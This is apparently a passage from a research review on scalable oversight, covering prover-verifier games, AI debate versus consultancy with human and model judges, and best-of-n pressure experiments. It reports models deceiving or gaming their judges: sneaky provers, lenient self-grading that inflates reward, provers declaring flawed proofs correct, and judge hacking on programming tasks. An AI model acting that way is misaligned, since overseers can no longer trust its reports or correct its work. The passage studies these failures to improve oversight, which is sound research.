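As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the checking model to confirm any faults the verifier reported. They counted a proof with no confirmed faults as correct, and discarded uncertain cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' labels in spot checks.

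The final model wrote and checked its own proofs, revising them until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had passed. Mathematicians then graded the best ones. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

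This is encouraging, because so much searching and revising gave the model many chances to find a false proof that would pass. However, the three competitions that the mathematicians graded had only 24 problems in total, and Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier accepted false proofs. The mathematicians assessed whether the proofs were correct and did not measure how easily people could tell.

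This result seems to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' failure with an equal-sized verifier, but the methods differ. Shao and colleagues' verifier wrote out its analysis and could check a proof many times, and they did not train a sneaky prover to exploit it. They also based part of the prover's reward on how honestly it assessed its own work. Before they added that reward, the prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

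*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), from Cohere, reports a similar problem when a model judges its own answers during training. The model marks each answer against a checklist of requirements, and without extra safeguards it becomes too lenient, so its reward rises even when its answers have not improved. With a separate verifier and a reward that used no answer key, the checklist method raised scores on an instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points.

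*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sneaky model to train a better critic. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The sneaky model rewrites a correct step in a solution as an incorrect one, and the critic has to detect the error. To confirm that the change is a real error, *SPC* has another model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. It keeps the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does.

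After two rounds of this game, the critic's accuracy on a standard error-finding test rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Because the sneaky model was the weaker player, the researchers matched it against an earlier version of the critic in the second round, which gave better results. Models of equal size can therefore be useful opponents, at least when the sneaky one may change only one step. The test used ordinary mistakes by other models, so it does not show whether the critic would resist a prover trained to deceive it.

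*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) makes the prover, instead of the verifier, resist deception. The prover solves a mathematics problem, and then a critic points out the error if the answer is wrong or invents one if it is right. The prover must decide whether to change its answer without being told which kind of critic it faces. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the original game to classification. One prover selects evidence to help the verifier, another selects evidence to mislead it, and the verifier can decline to answer when the evidence looks unreliable.

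*Verify to Amplify* (2026) is a theoretical study of how to learn a verifier that stays reliable while the prover changes. In one case it describes, a verifier that copies a perfect verifier's past verdicts fails because the prover responds to feedback by producing steps that the copied examples did not cover. A verifier that learns by interacting with the prover succeeds in the same case, and its guarantees cover provers that are still training or trying to deceive it.

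## Human judges in debates between AI models

In checkability training, the judge sees only the prover's side. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether adding an opponent, as in debate, helps people pick the right answer. Most experiments keep the same debaters and compare debate with another protocol, usually consultancy, so they don't show how judge accuracy changes as the prover becomes more capable. Two of the studies also tested human judges with stronger and weaker debaters, so they address that question most directly.

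### From no gain to a clear advantage

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question. The writers picked up to three short extracts as evidence and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

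Next, 194 people had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Everyone could open the passage, which was too long to read in that time. In some rounds they also saw the extracts, and in others they saw both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made people more accurate, and accuracy was highest when people saw them without the arguments.

The writers had worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

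A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a positive result with questions from the same collection. They hid the story from the judge, except for short certified quotations that the debaters could reveal, and let the exchange run as long as the judge wanted, with a small penalty for each extra round. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team.

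Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. The researchers read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped.

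In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Their 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, again without seeing the stories. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate batch of questions, people who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

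In earlier tests, people who could read the stories without a time limit scored 89% on hard questions of this kind. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all those readers had answered correctly, so the ceiling for their set is between 89% and 100%. With a floor of 60%, debate closed 70% to 97% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and consultancy closed 45% to 62%. These figures describe the judges' accuracy, since no model was trained on their verdicts.

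### Raising the debaters' skill

Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, which allows a rough comparison between weaker and stronger advocates:

| Advocates | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |

Michael and colleagues treat the human advocates as more skilled than GPT-4. On that reading, greater skill made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, but each change is only about six points, and with so few sessions either could be due to chance. The conditions also differed in other ways, because the researchers added consultancy and the GPT-4 sessions partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over time.

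GPT-4's poor lying plausibly explains the pattern in consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies gave it away. By contrast, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. GPT-4 also quoted far less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

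Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill more systematically, using a model as the judge. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-n sampling, in which a second model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive of up to 32 arguments. Others revised their arguments after criticism. The researchers rated the debaters by having them compete against each other, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions.

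The judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every model was more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with its rating. The stronger debaters used longer quotations and invented fewer of them, which may explain part of the trend, since the story usually contains better evidence for the right answer. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness, however, helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

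Judge accuracy falls in consultancy partly because half of all consultants defend a wrong answer. If consultants always convince the judge, accuracy is exactly 50%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the model judge was much too trusting, believing the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of consultants' answers can be right at most 60% of the time, even if every answer it rejects is wrong. When two copies of the same model debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so greater persuasiveness does not automatically lower accuracy. Michael reports that the benefit of stronger debaters also appeared in later work with trained debaters and a better-calibrated judge.

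There is less evidence from human judges. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgments of two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. People judged these debates less accurately than any of the GPT-4 debates. The weaker consultants were also less able to mislead people, which fits the pattern from the model judge.

Other details suggest that human accuracy is only loosely related to debater rating. The rating gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and the best GPT-4-Turbo debater, yet human accuracy was about the same for both weaker models. In several batches of debates between GPT-4 models, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, although the researchers used no selection in the first batch and best-of-16 in the last. Each batch had different questions, which could hide a modest effect of selection. Still, a better underlying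 model seems to have helped human judges more than selecting its most persuasive arguments did.

### Judges who already hold a view

People already have opinions on many real questions, unlike questions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate still helps when people have prior opinions, using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

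The COVID-19 experiment had 68 people, half of them sceptics, judge claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advocates and could cite reference sources. Each person gave a verdict before and after three rounds of discussion. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be due to chance.

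Much of the difference came from wrong consultants persuading people to abandon a right answer. Of the people who began with the right answer, only 49% kept it when the consultant argued against it. Across all consultancy sessions, people ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people's beliefs are weaker, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. In one debate, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that it funded research and then decided the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will find the false statement more plausible, and the debater defending it argues that a country cannot ban something that does not exist.

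Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one session, so one debate couldn't influence the next verdict. The study analysed 507 human decisions across five set-ups. The next table compares its main debate and consultancy groups with those in the COVID-19 experiment. The last two columns show the share of all judgments that changed in each direction.

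| Study and protocol | Judgments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

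In both studies, debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did, but it led far fewer judges away from the right answer. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting judges from being misled, which is the danger that more capable provers are said to pose.

Carro and colleagues' headline gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance. Two further groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% over 324 judgments. This ten-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but people still got about four in ten questions wrong.

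In the main debate group, accuracy rose most among people who began with a false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Another group judged a related claim that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after the debate, too small a difference to show that they applied what they had learned to the related claim.

### When people trust the model

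Assigning sides to the debaters removes a bias that matters in ordinary use, where people know the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with a language model answered factual questions more accurately than both the model and unaided people. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer, and people did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

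That strategy, like accepting every solution unread, scores higher as the model improves, even though people catch none of the model's errors on the questions where they defer to it.

In a first experiment, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to answer difficult questions on subjects such as law and surgery. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it did worse than the model alone, at 69%. Others also read a one-round debate, with an argument for each answer, and were right 73% of the time, which is not reliably different from the model alone.

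The main experiment gave 106 people 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and could check it online. Half of the people also received research questions, written by GPT-4, that were meant to help them test its answer, but these did not improve accuracy overall. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment did not include a debate with several rounds, so it cannot show whether a real opponent would have kept people from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

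### Confidence

If confident judges are usually right, a developer can train only on their verdicts. Confident judges were usually right in debates about hidden stories. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, which was the case for 65% of questions. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure.

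The same filter helped less on factual claims. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained.

Judges' confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy after consultancy than after debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% during consultancy, a larger rise than in debate, while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score.

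### Panels of judges

Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had judged the same question. Weighting up to six votes by confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from correcting careless judges and how much from showing the panel different debates, in some of which the honest debater argued better.

Carro and colleagues found the improvement with weighted voting in 72 groups of three that they assembled afterwards from people who had read the same debate but had not voted together. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, so the groups' accuracy after the debate was roughly what independent judges would achieve.

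Majority voting did not reliably correct a false belief that most panel members started with. The majority verdict after the debate was right 83.3% of the time when most members began with the true general belief, but 41.7% of the time when most began with the false one.

Discussion improved accuracy less than counting votes did. In groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who discussed the question with two language models, it rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes are within the range expected by chance.

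### Language models as judges of the same debates

When Khan and colleagues' best model judge could not read the story, it was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no arguments. It was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging with no arguments and judging with the story. Human judges were more accurate than the model with every protocol. The model judges favoured longer arguments, were swayed by the order of the answers, and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Extra rounds of debate made the weaker model judges less accurate.

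Rahman and colleagues found a smaller difference on COVID-19 claims. An ordinary model judge was right 69.8% of the time with debate, almost the same as people (70.1%). Models told to imitate a person with a particular background and beliefs reached 78.5%. The models may already have known some of the facts, so the higher accuracy does not show that they weighed the arguments better.

Prior knowledge is an even bigger complication in Carro and colleagues' tests, where most of the commercial models already knew the answer to about 85% to 93% of the questions. Reading the debate changed their accuracy as follows:

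| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the increase in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the decrease for Gemma, a small open model, are clearly larger than chance would explain. The other two small models also became less accurate. Consultancy was no better than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

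To get judges that were wrong more often, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 and 10 points, respectively. With Claude Sonnet 4, it strengthened whichever belief the model had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one. These judges had conflicting instructions to answer from the assigned viewpoint but abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so some of them may have been role-playing.

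Models judging in panels tended to follow the majority. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time if they were in the minority after the debate, and 8% of the time if they were in the majority. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models and different assigned backgrounds, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

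### Finding evidence or checking arguments

The best results in this line of work come from judges who could not see the story, so one objection is that debate may have helped mainly by finding evidence for them. Several findings support this objection. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, extracts helped judges but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues tested model judges with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, so the debaters' own words mostly helped the side that was wrong. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations. The most common reason people misjudged a debate, present in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

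The amount of text revealed cannot explain debate's lead over consultancy. Michael and colleagues' judges saw 3.5% of the story in an average debate and 5.8% in an average consultancy, yet were more accurate after the debates. An honest opponent may have picked more relevant lines, which would still be a kind of search. Michael and colleagues suggest another mechanism, closer to checking, in which a claim becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less direct evidence for it.

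Carro and colleagues' experiment had no hidden text. Without certified quotations, judges had to decide which account was more credible, and human judges still improved. But the debaters knew facts that the judges did not, such as when Concorde entered service. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies missing information, which would explain why model judges that already had the information gained so little.

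Accuracy was also far lower than with hidden stories, at about 59% after the debate compared with 84% to 88%. The questions were different, so the lack of certified evidence is only one possible reason. It would fit Khan and colleagues' warning that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

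A cleaner test would give people every fact they need for a problem that is too hard for them, then vary the strength of the debaters. None of these experiments does that. Researchers have come closer by using weaker models as judges, which lets them control both what the judge sees and how capable it is.

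## Debate experiments that vary strength without training

Using models as judges lets researchers run the same debate thousands of times and change one player at a time. They make the debaters stronger by choosing a more capable model, or by sampling many arguments and keeping the best. Neither method changes a model's weights, so the debaters don't learn from the judge's verdicts.

### Swapping in stronger debaters

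Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models are better critics but are also harder to criticise. This does not settle whether a judge does better or worse when every model in a debate improves. According to Elasky and colleagues, that study and a later one on code found that model-written critiques help people spot flaws, although the critics sometimes invent problems.

Kenton and colleagues studied this in 2024 with experiments on nine tasks, using about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The ninth task used images.

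Five debaters, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling, were rated by how often each one won. When the article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When the judge could see everything, the ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. The advantage of arguing for the truth also grew with rating only on the hidden-article tasks. The evidence that stronger debaters help is therefore weakest when the judge has the information but lacks ability, which is the situation a more capable prover creates.

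The judge's strength also mattered. Kenton and colleagues had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate in front of four judge models, and compared each judge's accuracy after the debate with its accuracy when answering alone. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate, and did the same to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

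Debate looked better when the prover could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the strongest judge was about as accurate overall as in consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate. A developer might still prefer debate for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

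Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about as accurate when Gemini 1.5 Pro debated with a single sampled argument as when it chose the most persuasive of four. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but four samples may be too few. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, versions of GPT-4-Turbo that drew 8, 16 or 32 samples took the top three places with each of three model judges.

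*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to relate the success of oversight to the gap in capability more systematically, by comparing each player's performance in an oversight game with a rating of its general ability. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the debaters' performance stayed constant as their general ability rose, while the judge's performance improved with its own ability.

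To illustrate this pattern with invented numbers, suppose that all debaters have a game rating of 1,000, whatever their general ability, and that a judge's game rating rises by half a point for each point of general ability. Under the Elo formula, a judge with a game rating of 1,100 would succeed 64% of the time. Giving the debaters another 200 points of general ability would not change that rate. Replacing the judge with one that has 200 fewer points of general ability would lower the judge's game rating to 1,000 and its success rate to 50%. Both changes widen the gap in general ability by 200 points, but only the weaker judge makes more mistakes.

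The flat result for debaters may not hold in real oversight. The study describes it as expected because the two sides work against each other, but this assumes that both really compete. Better judges may also have known more of the answers beforehand. Carro and colleagues argue that researchers need to record a judge's belief before the debate because the questions may have been in its training data. The study also examined nested oversight, in which models supervise progressively stronger ones. In Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of four games at a given capability gap, but success declined in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

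### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues asked why debate helps some judges and not others. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem. The prover wrote a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and then both spoke for two rounds. In the baseline, open consultancy, the judge heard only from the prover.

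The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 in each pairing. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself, according to the researchers' review of transcripts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
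| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

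In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. On the code problems, judges did no better with two independent consultants than with one, and the smallest judge did worse.

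Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. In the two pairings where debate failed, this gap was close to zero, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. Once a critic had spoken, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking and instead summarised what each side had said.

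The result depends on whether the critic checks solutions better than the judge it is paired with. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the models in the two failed pairings, so that difference does not explain the failures.

The researchers cannot separate the two conditions, because there were only five pairings and in each one the conditions either both held or both failed. They also cannot rule out that both conditions simply reflect more capable models.

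A further test suggests that the critic matters more than the judge. The researchers kept the transcripts from the first pairing but replaced the judge with the larger Qwen model that had written them. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With debate, both judges were about as accurate as the critic, and the larger one gained less from it. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also roughly halved debate's advantage, to 7.3 points, because the judge did better with consultancy when it wasn't told to be sceptical.

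If the judge's accuracy mostly follows the critic's, the judge offers little independent protection, and a stronger prover should lower the judge's accuracy only when the critic gets worse at classifying the prover's answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives direct evidence that the judge follows the critic. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code, recall (the share of cases the judge identified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the cases that mislead a good critic are harder. Still, the researchers suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The high rates of checking in the table don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

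The same update added three pairings on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it read the solution with no further argument, so debate had only undone the harm that the consultant's advocacy caused. But on code with the larger Qwen pairing, debate was also far better than reading the solution alone (0.833 against 0.661).

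A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because judges accept more solutions in consultancy and a judge who guesses at random scores lower when accepting nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues calculated that guessing at the observed acceptance rates would give debate an advantage of only about one point in the larger Qwen pairing on code. They also reported that balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose by 14.3 points and plain accuracy by 7.6 points.

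The commenter also said that a critic who is free to agree is not really a debater, and that the protocol amounts to a grader with extra steps. The results on rebuttals support that description, because the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution and the critic's first message. The back-and-forth that distinguishes a debate from a review added no measurable benefit.

### Debaters who are both wrong, and debaters who can agree

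In an earlier format, each debater wrote a solution and defended it. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that this could badly mislead a judge when both solutions were wrong. With GPT-5 as both debaters on a set of programming problems, the judge's verdicts in such cases were 11% accurate after a debate and 62% accurate after two separate consultancies. After seeing two confident models answer each other's objections, the judge tended to conclude that one of them had to be right.

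Debate changed 21% of the verdicts that the judge had given without a transcript, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. The two consultancies changed only 4.6%. More capable debaters would both be wrong less often, but the cases where they still were would be the ones in which the judge most needs help. Experiments that always assign one debater the right answer cannot detect this problem.

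Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace competitive debate with collaboration. Two models that disagree look for the point where their arguments diverge, called the crux. After each exchange, either model can adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then chooses the final answer.

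The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models was right at first. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Guessing at random between the two proposed answers would be right 50% of the time, so the adversarial arguments helped these judges only by narrowing the options to two. This test is harder than most because the judges were small models and even the debaters often got the questions wrong.

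Disagreement resolution did better mainly because the models, rather than the judge, usually decided the answer. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost always accepted their shared mistakes. The method did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model, although a developer might not know which model that is.

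With the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points when the judge was weakest and lost by about 3 points with stronger judges. This fits the idea that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to use a debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason in good faith. A prover that has learned to win approval may not, and it could try to persuade the other model as well as the judge. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far unstructured debate can be trusted.

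### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

These experiments all measure how well a judge labels answers. Arcadia Alignment instead asked whether optimizing a prover for the judge's approval makes the prover more accurate. To avoid the cost of training, it used nested best-of-n sampling, which imitates a prover and a critic each trying to win.

The method starts with a pool of *N* solutions to one problem, each with a judge's score. If the researchers draw *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance of choosing the solution ranked *r* from the bottom is:

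(*r* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

With two draws from a pool of two solutions, the higher-scoring one has a 75% chance of being selected and the other has a 25% chance. Raising *n* selects more strongly for prover solutions that the judge favors. The researchers can calculate the effect of any *n* from the same pool without generating new solutions.

In an invented example, a problem has one correct solution and one wrong but polished one. Before seeing any critique, the judge gives the correct solution a 0.7 chance of being right and the wrong one 0.9. Each solution has two possible critiques. One critique of the correct solution leaves the judge's score at 0.7, and the other lowers it to 0.5. One critique of the wrong solution misses the error and lowers the score only to 0.8, while the other finds the error and lowers it to 0.1.

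An ordinary critic picks one of its two critiques at random, so each solution gets its average score. An optimised critic draws twice and keeps the critique that hurts the solution more, so the more damaging one counts for 75% of the score. The prover then uses best-of-2 to choose between the solutions:

| Who influences the judge | Score of correct solution | Score of wrong solution | Chance that the prover submits the correct one |
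|---|---|---|---|
| Prover only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25% |
| Prover and ordinary critic | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% |
| Prover and optimised critic | 0.55 | 0.28 | 75% |

Without a critic, selection raises the prover's average score from 0.80 to 0.85 but lowers its accuracy from 50% to 25%. The ordinary critic reverses the order of the two solutions' scores, so the same selection favours the correct one. Optimising the critic lowers both scores without changing their order, so accuracy stays the same. Optimisation would help if the ordinary critic fell just short of reversing the order.

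Arcadia Alignment ran the full version on 28 questions, with 50 solutions to each, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took more than 52,000 model calls per question, at a cost of about $500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B judged them by answering "yes" or "no" in a single token. The questions came from programming contests, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

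When the prover was optimised against the judge alone, the result depended on the task. The judge hacking already noted on programming problems follows the pattern in the first row of the invented example, and the Lean proofs also showed signs of it. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. A weak judge can therefore be a useful guide, but on some tasks it makes mistakes often enough that they show up in as few as ten samples.

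Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal by the prover raised accuracy further on programming and the grid puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained these gains, the researchers let the prover think for as many tokens as the debate would have used. Debate still did better on programming and the grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

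Optimising the critic made no significant difference on average. It did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critics found an input on which the program failed. One of these problems asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The prover had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critic tried several small cases and concluded that the formula matched them all, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic tried a centre point with two neighbours and said that the answer was 4, where the formula gives 6. This lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

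The correct answer in that case is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour takes three more steps on average. The critic correctly said that the formula fails but gave the wrong value, and the judge was still completely convinced. A similar error in a critique of a correct program could persuade the judge to reject the program.

These averages come from few questions, so they could hide a moderate benefit from stronger critics. Sonnet also debated without its usual private reasoning. Its critics often listed several false flaws before a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by the time they raised it. Letting the judge reason before its verdict changed little on the programming problems, except that the prover became more accurate when it had no critic.

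In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but picking out the most damaging critique added almost nothing, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the critic's value may therefore come from making a noisy judge more consistent.

### Turning up the pressure on an image classifier

The earlier image classifier example covers the whole range from no optimisation to the maximum. A lone agent's accuracy fell as it became more capable, while a debater's stayed flat. The judge is a small network that sees only four of a picture's 36 squares. A lone agent sees the whole picture, names what it shows and reveals four squares. In debate, an adversary chooses two of the four.

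The experimenters controlled the agents' strength with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the best ones. If it picks from all 58,905 possible sets of four squares, its choice isn't optimized to convince the judge. With fewer top-ranked sets to pick from, it comes closer to choosing the one that the judge finds most convincing.

Across six versions of the image sets, the lone agent's classification accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between zero pressure and full strength. In debate, the change ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. On one set of altered handwritten digits, for example, both started at 94.7%, but the lone agent fell to 72.0% while the debater ended at 93.3%.

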